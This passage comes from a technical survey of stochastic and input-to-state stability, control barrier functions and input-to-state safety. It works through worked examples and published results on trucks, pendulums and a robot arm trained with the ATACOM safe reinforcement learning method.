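Deng and colleagues construct controllers of this kind for systems built as a chain of equations. They use fourth powers in V, which suit the curvature term better than squares. If the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, as it does here, they can also adapt the controller during operation and bring the state to zero. In their simulation, the state converged even though the estimated noise parameter settled at about 2.5 instead of its true value of 4.

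The same example shows how far an average can be from a typical run. With u = −x and s = 2, the solution x(t) = x(0)·exp(−3t + 2B(t)) converges to zero with probability one. At t = 3, the median size is about 0.0001 times the starting value, but the root-mean-square size is 20 times the starting value because a few enormous excursions dominate the average. An engineer looking at a hundred simulated runs would probably judge this loop safe.

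### From one moment to a whole mission

Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/ε times its average with probability at most ε, so a bound on the average gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − ε. This bound is often loose. In the example with uniform noise, it guarantees |x| ≤ 1.32 with 99% probability, which is worse than the bound of 1 that always holds. The true 99% level is about 0.34. The proof by Cui and colleagues also uses Markov's inequality, so the noise term in their bound grows like 2/ε.

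Noise-to-state stability also concerns one moment at a time. If a bound holds with 99% probability at each of 1,000 steps, nearly every run could still break it at some step. Culbertson and colleagues therefore put the whole period inside the probability. Their input-to-state stability in probability (ISSp), which Teel, Hespanha and Subbaraman had also discussed in *Stochastic difference inclusions*, requires that for every ε, every horizon K and every noise distribution with a finite p-th moment, there are functions β and γ such that

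|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(‖w‖ₚ) for all k ≤ K

with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ‖w‖ₚ is the p-th root of the average of |w|^p.

The definition alone excludes very little, because β and γ may depend on K and on the distribution. Even the unstable loop x(k+1) = 2x(k) + w(k) satisfies it, with β(r, k) = 2^(2K−k)·r and γ large enough to cover the accumulated noise. This β decays in k but is at least 2^k·r throughout the horizon. The useful information is in the Lyapunov condition, which this loop fails, and in the explicit probability that follows from it.

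That probability comes from Ville's inequality. If a nonnegative quantity never increases on average, the chance that it ever exceeds L is at most its starting value divided by L. A gambler in a fair game, for example, has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten times the initial stake. With noise, V itself can increase by up to c per step on average. But V(x(k)) + c·(K − k), which includes an allowance for the noise still to come, does not. Hence

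P(V exceeds L at some step up to K) ≤ (V(x(0)) + cK)/L.

Culbertson and colleagues also rescale V over time, so that the bound includes a decaying transient.

The choice of V matters even more here than for a deterministic gain. If the example starts at zero, V = x² shows that |x| stays below 8.2 for 1,000 steps with at least 95% probability, but that level is too high to be useful. With V = exp(20x²), V increases by at most 0.075 per step on average, so the probability of leaving |x| ≤ 0.61 within 1,000 steps is at most 76/exp(20·0.61²), or 4.5%. This holds for both the uniform noise and Gaussian noise of the same variance. For the Gaussian noise, adding up the probabilities of exceeding the level at each step gives a lower level, 0.54.

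Culbertson and colleagues saw the same weakness with a quadratic V. In 1,500 simulated runs of a point mass under a linear quadratic regulator, the guarantee always held, but the guaranteed probability was far below the observed one.

Under Gaussian noise, large excursions eventually occur. In the example, at 100 steps per second, |x| exceeds 0.5 about once every minute or two but would typically take thousands of years to exceed 1. The expected-decrease condition also limits how long the state stays far from equilibrium. If ℓ = aV, the state returns to any set V ≤ v with v > c/a, and Culbertson and colleagues bound the average time this takes. In the example, the state returns from x = 1 to within 0.19 of equilibrium in at most 32 steps on average.

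### When the pushes are related

These improvements all rely on the noise being independent from step to step, or at least having mean zero given the past. Suppose w is drawn once, uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and stays constant. A single reading of w has the same distribution as before, but the state now converges to 10w, and |x| exceeds 0.9 in the long run in 10% of runs. If w changes only every 20 steps, the standard deviation of x just before each change is 0.51, almost four times the value for independent noise. A gust of wind that lasts a second is also correlated from step to step, because it covers many steps of a fast controller.

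Culbertson and colleagues apply their method to a simulated two-legged robot on uneven ground, where the disturbance is the height of each step. An ISS proof must cover every sequence of heights within the limit, including a staircase, where every step goes in the same direction. They instead drew the heights independently from a Gaussian distribution cut off at three standard deviations. Their result therefore does not cover a real staircase, but it gave less restrictive limits on step height for both gaits they tested. The probability guaranteed over ten steps fell quickly as the steps got higher, although the simulated robot kept walking at all the heights that met the expected-decrease condition. The guaranteed probability is also partly empirical, because they estimated the noise constant by sampling.

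Errors of a learned model or policy usually depend on the state as well. A network makes the same error each time it receives the same state, and that error may point away from the equilibrium. An error of 0.1 times the sign of x averages zero over symmetric data, so it could look like noise in a histogram, but it drives a positive state in the example to 1. The worst-case bound is the right one for such errors and for disturbances chosen by an adversary who can see the state.

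When a disturbance includes both systematic error and random noise, one can treat them separately. If the example has a systematic error of at most 0.02 in addition to the uniform noise, the systematic error contributes at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and the noise contributes a standard deviation of 0.13. Treating both as worst cases would give a bound of 1.2.

### Learned controllers under random noise

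Recent work on neural controllers mostly aims for a probability of success rather than a gain. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a neural controller and a neural certificate together for systems driven by Brownian motion. The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states, and its conditions guide the controller's training. This bound addresses the practical question of whether the system will succeed more directly than ISS does, but it holds only for one noise model. If the real noise is twice as strong, the certificate has to be checked again, whereas a noise-to-state gain would immediately give a new bound on the state.

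In continuous time, the expected-decrease condition suits the branch-and-bound programs described earlier, because LV contains only V and its first two derivatives. In discrete time, a program must also average V over the noise at every state. In both cases, a check on a bounded region applies under Gaussian noise only until the state first leaves the region, so it supports claims only about finite missions.

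*Robust stabilization of hyperbolic PDE-ODE systems via Neural Operator-approximated gain kernels* (2025) is closer to the classical stability results and covers systems whose parameters change at random, with a controller that uses a neural network to approximate the feedback gains. The mean-square state converges exponentially to zero if the network's error is small enough and the random parameters stay close enough, on average, to the values assumed in the design. Both effects add terms to the Lyapunov estimate, but under these conditions the decay outweighs them. Convergence to zero is possible because these perturbations shrink with the state, unlike sensor noise.

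For predictive controllers, *Regret and Conservatism of Distributionally Robust Constrained Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023) assumes exponential ISS in probability without proving it. *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC* (2025) notes that existing stability results bound only averaged quantities, and instead identifies the random process that the closed loop approaches in the long run. In the scalar example, that process has the nearly normal distribution with standard deviation 0.13, which gives the frequency of an excursion of any size without the looseness of Markov's or Ville's inequality.

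## From a bounded state to a safe one

An ISS bound limits how far the state can get from equilibrium, but it guarantees safety only if it fits within the machine's own limits, such as the edge of a lane, the range of a joint or the temperature at which a motor fails. The earlier loop with gain 10 keeps its state within 1 of equilibrium in the long run if disturbances are at most 0.1. If that state is a car's lateral position in metres and the car has half a metre to spare on each side, the bound doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

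Even when the long-run bound is narrow enough, the transient can cross the limit. Let p be a car's distance from the middle of its lane in metres, v its sideways speed and d a sideways acceleration caused by wind, with

p' = v,  v' = −p − 2v + d.

In the long run |p| is at most max|d|, so with wind of up to 0.2 m/s² the car eventually stays within its half-metre margin. But it can leave the lane before then, even though the loop is ISS. Suppose the car starts within the margin at p = 0.4, drifting outwards at 1 m/s. Even without wind, p(t) = (0.4 + 1.4t)e^(−t), which reaches 0.69 after 0.7 seconds. As Schoellig and colleagues point out, satisfying a constraint now does not ensure satisfying it later. Safety requires an invariant set that lies inside the limits.

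### Fitting an invariant set inside the limits

An ISS-Lyapunov function supplies such sets: as in the proof of the ISS bound, V ≤ c is invariant if V falls wherever V > c for every disturbance up to size D. For the car, let q = p + v and V = p² + q². Then q' = −q + d and p' = −p + q, so

V' = −2p² + 2pq − 2q² + 2qd ≤ −V + 2√V·|d|.

V falls while √V is above 2|d|, so the disc √V ≤ r is invariant for every r ≥ 2D. It fits inside the lane if r ≤ 0.5. The car passes if some r meets both conditions, which is true for wind up to 0.25 m/s². The largest disc that fits, √V ≤ 0.5, gives the safe starting states. The example starts at √V = 1.46, far outside it.

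Each additional limit can require a smaller disc. Since v = q − p, the sideways speed within the disc can be as high as √2·r, so a speed limit of 0.6 m/s would require r ≤ 0.42. In general, for V = xᵀPx and a limit |aᵀx| ≤ L, every state in the set V ≤ c satisfies the limit if c·aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ L².

A failed test may only mean that V has the wrong shape. The square |p| ≤ 0.5, |q| ≤ 0.5 is invariant for wind up to 0.5 m/s², twice what the disc allows. A constant wind of 0.5 m/s² holds the car at the edge, so no other set could guarantee safety in stronger wind. An overestimated gain can also make a safe controller fail the test, because it makes the smallest invariant set look larger than it is.

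### Barrier functions

Lyapunov functions are an awkward tool for some limits. Their level sets surround an equilibrium, whereas a truck that follows another vehicle is safe at any sufficient distance, and nobody needs it to converge to a particular one. A barrier function h describes the safe set directly: h is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The set is invariant if

h' ≥ −α(h),

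where α is increasing and α(0) = 0. With α(h) = 2h, for example, h may fall at a rate of up to 2 when h = 1, but only 0.2 when h = 0.1, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Any level set V ≤ c that is invariant in this way gives a barrier function h = c − V.

If the controller has not been chosen yet, h must allow some control that satisfies the inequality at each state. The inequality should also hold a little way outside the safe set, because a disturbance can push the state there. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) show in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* how this can fail for a pendulum with limits on its angle θ and its speed. They first try an ellipse, h = 1 − θ²/a² − θ'²/b². If the pendulum is momentarily at rest beyond the angle limit, no torque can change h at that instant. Subtracting θθ'/(ab) from h tilts the ellipse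 and removes the problem.

A barrier function can also protect a system from a learned policy. For systems that are affine in the control, the barrier inequality is linear in u. A safety filter passes the policy's action through if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise applies the nearest action that does. The safety proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds however large or opaque the network is.

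The hard part is then finding h. Schoellig and colleagues describe reachability analysis, which computes the largest safe set on a grid, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier function usually covers only part of that set. A third option, the predictive safety filter, needs only a small invariant set. At each step, it checks that a planned backup trajectory would still reach that set without violating a constraint.

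### Input-to-state safety

A barrier function for the undisturbed loop can be as fragile as a Lyapunov function for one. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, take

x' = −x + x²u

with the limit x ≤ 2, so h = 2 − x. With u = 0, x simply decays and the limit holds. If an actuator error of 1 then enters, a state that starts at 2 goes to infinity in 0.69 units of time.

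Their remedy is input-to-state safety. The loop has this property if, for every disturbance up to some size, the state stays in a slightly larger set, h ≥ −γ(max|d|), where γ is of class K. Suppose that someone has shown

h' ≥ −2h − |d|

and that |d| never exceeds 0.2. At h = −0.1 the right-hand side is 0.2 − |d|, which is not negative, so h cannot fall below −0.1 if it starts above. More precisely,

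h(t) ≥ −0.1 + (h(0) + 0.1)·e^(−2t).

If h is measured in metres, the state may overstep the limit by 10 cm. To restore the original limit, the designer replaces h with h − 0.1 and designs the controller so that the same inequality holds for the new function. Then h − 0.1 never falls below −0.1, so h never falls below zero. This tighter limit reduces the usable space by 10 cm, and the controller has to intervene sooner.

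A coefficient larger than 2 also reduces the enlargement. With 10, it would be 0.02 instead of 0.1. But the controller may then let the state approach the limit five times as fast from the same distance, which leaves less time to act and demands more from the actuators.

Kolathaya and Ames obtain such inequalities by adapting Sontag's correction term. Let b(x) = ∇h(x)G(x), the rate at which one unit of control raises h. Adding bᵀ/ε to a control law that is safe without disturbances gives

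h' ≥ −α(h) + |b|²/ε + b·d ≥ −α(h) − ε|d|²/4.

For their example with ε = 1, the correction is −x² and the guarantee is x ≤ 2 + d²/4. This bound is conservative, since the corrected loop keeps x within the original limit for every disturbance up to 4.5.

### Robustness only where it is needed

With α(h) = ah, the enlargement is ε|d|²/(4a). A small ε keeps it small, but it also makes the correction strong everywhere, even far from any danger. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, therefore let ε grow with h, for instance as ε₀·e^(λh). The correction is then strong near the boundary and weak far from it. The guaranteed lowest value of h solves

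h = −ε₀·e^(λh)·D²/(4a),

and the proof requires only that ε never decreases as h increases. In their simulations of a truck behind a braking vehicle, a constant ε of 2.5 allowed h to become negative. A constant 1.5 kept h positive, but the truck then left such a large gap at steady speed that other drivers would probably have cut in. The tunable version avoided both problems.

Alan and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a full-size class-8 truck without a trailer. In this test, h is the gap to the vehicle ahead minus a required distance, which depends on both vehicles' speeds and is 2 m at standstill. The vehicle ahead brakes hard from 16 m/s. To make the runs comparable, they gave the truck's controller a recording of the lead vehicle's motion.

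A filter based on the plain barrier function kept h positive in simulation but repeatedly failed on the real truck, because the truck responded to acceleration commands with a delay. The commanded and actual accelerations differed by up to about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues treated this difference as the disturbance, assumed a bound of 4.5 m/s², and ran three trials with each of nine parameter pairs. The table shows six of these pairs. The extra gap is the increase over the intended gap of 25 m at steady speed.

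| ε₀ | λ | Extra gap (m) | Lowest h in trials (m) | Guaranteed lowest h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.43 | 22.09 | −40.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.69 | 1.02 | −202.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.54 | −0.45 | −253.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.34 | 0.78 | −7.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.70 | 0.35 | −4.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.22 | −1.27 | −3.80 |

The second and fourth rows describe trucks that behaved almost identically, yet one guarantee is 29 times as tight as the other. The last row has the tightest guarantee and the worst result in the trials. A guarantee covers the worst disturbance within the bound, so it poorly predicts how a controller ranks in one braking manoeuvre.

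None of these guarantees rules out a collision. At standstill h is the gap minus 2 m, so even h ≥ −3.80 would allow a gap of −1.8 m. Adding 4.38 m to the required distance would turn the fifth row into a guarantee of the original requirement, if 4.5 m/s² bounds the disturbance. That figure comes from measurements under one controller, and a delayed actuator produces a larger error when the command changes more abruptly.

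### The actuator has to be strong enough

The correction also asks for control effort that the machine may not have. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, derive the smallest ε that an actuator can support at a given state,

ε ≥ |b|²/(∇h·f + α(h) + max b·u),

where f is the system's motion without control and the maximum runs over the permitted controls. If the denominator is negative, no choice of ε helps, because the actuator could not keep the state safe even without disturbances.

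Their example is x₁' = −x₂, x₂' = u + d, with h = x₁ − x₂, α(h) = h and |u| ≤ 15. On the boundary at x₂ = 0, ε must be at least 1/15, or 0.067. Two of the five values they tried for ε₀, 0.018 and 0.030, are too small. At that point, these values require corrections of 55 and 33, which exceed the actuator's limit of 15. For disturbances of up to 3, the smallest permitted ε gives an enlargement of 0.15. A designer who needs a smaller enlargement has to tighten the limit or use a stronger motor.

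### Reinforcement learning on a constraint manifold

A robot that learns by trial and error on real hardware needs protection during training as well as afterwards. Many safe reinforcement learning methods only limit the expected total of constraint violations, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) notes that these methods often violate constraints during training. The paper's own method, ATACOM, redefines the actions so that every action the policy can choose is safe if the model is exact.

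The limits take the form k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state. Each limit has a slack variable μ ≥ 0 that measures the remaining margin. The constraint manifold is the surface on which c = k(s) + μ equals zero. Every limit holds as long as the robot and its slack variables move along this surface, so the policy's action only selects a direction tangent to it.

In the simplest case the limit is s ≤ 0 and the robot's speed is the control, s' = u. Let the slack obey μ' = μ·u₂, where u₂ is a second, artificial control. To keep s + μ at zero, the two speeds must cancel, so u = −μ·u₂. The tangent direction is (−μ, 1)/√(1 + μ²), and an action A moves the robot at the speed

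s' = −A·μ/√(1 + μ²).

An action of size 1 moves the robot at a speed of 0.995 when the robot is 10 away from the limit, 0.0995 when it is 0.1 away, and 0 at the limit. Even if the policy chooses actions at random, the robot never crosses the limit.

The full controller has two more terms. One cancels the motion that the system would have without control, if that motion affects the limits. The other is proportional to −λc and pulls the state back to the surface after a violation. When the real dynamics differ from the model by an error e, with |e| ≤ ω, Liu and colleagues take V = |c|²/2 and obtain

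V' ≤ −λ|c|² + Lω|c|,

where L bounds the slope of k. So |c| falls whenever it exceeds Lω/λ, and because μ is never negative, the violation k(s) also ends up at or below that level. With L = 1, ω = 0.2 and λ = 2 it is 0.1, the same as in the barrier example.

This is an ISS theorem, but its state is c, the distance from the constraint surface. It doesn't show that the robot reaches its target or even comes to rest. The theorem also assumes that the actuators can always deliver the required control, that the number of limits active at once never exceeds the number of controls, and that the robot starts close enough to the surface.

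In simulation, Liu and colleagues trained a seven-joint robot arm to play air hockey while the controller assumed maximum speeds between 50% and 150% of the true ones. Overestimates led to more violations, because the controller relied on speeds that the arm could not reach. This mismatch breaks the assumption about the actuators, so a larger λ would not necessarily help. With the correct model, violations occurred in 0.1% of episodes. The main causes were tracking errors and the fact that the controller acted only 50 times per second, whereas the theorem assumes continuous time.

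They then moved a pretrained policy to a real arm, where its success rate at scoring dropped to 12%, from 87% in simulation. After 3,000 more episodes of training on the arm, which took about 24 hours, the rate had risen to 71%, compared with 30% for a planning method that hit the puck harder. The policy was worse after the first 500 episodes than at the start. Even so, the largest violation stayed close to zero in the evaluations, which took place every 500 episodes, as one would hope from a method whose safety does not depend on the quality of the policy.

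Moving obstacles were harder. In a two-dimensional simulation with ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns at up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed, the robot reached its target in 87% of runs when the controller was given their exact velocities, and in 24% when it treated them as stationary. Some collisions were unavoidable once the robot was boxed in or slower than the obstacle. Preventing them would require limits that keep the robot out of such situations.

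*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies the same layer to actions from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into robot commands. Spheres around critical parts of the robot define the distance limits. The robot's state may change faster than the network issues actions, so a command that was safe when computed may become unsafe.

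### When the disturbance is larger than assumed

The effect of a disturbance larger than the assumed bound depends on why the guarantee stops there. If the inequality h' ≥ −2h − |d| holds for all states and disturbances, safety degrades gradually. Suppose the designer tightened the limit by 0.1 to allow for |d| ≤ 0.2, and a disturbance of 0.5 arrives. The state can overstep the original limit by up to 0.15 if the disturbance persists, but by at most 0.027 if it lasts only 0.1 units of time, and afterwards the state returns.

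Other loops fail abruptly. In the example of Kolathaya and Ames with u = 0, the limit x ≤ 2 holds for every disturbance up to 0.5. Under a constant disturbance of 0.51, a state that starts at 2 reaches infinity after 3.9 units of time. With their correction, the limit holds up to 4.5, and a constant disturbance of 5 takes the state only to 2.13. A statement of the form "safe for disturbances up to D" is correct for both loops, but it doesn't show whether failure beyond D is gradual or abrupt. An engineer should therefore ask for the bound as a function of the disturbance, and for the region and actuator limits within which it holds.

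The software also needs a rule for states in which no permitted action satisfies the constraint, because a plain filter has no solution to return there. Schoellig and colleagues describe soft constraints, which allow a temporary violation at a high penalty, and ATACOM uses the action that comes closest to satisfying its equation. Both rules keep the controller running but don't restore the guarantee.
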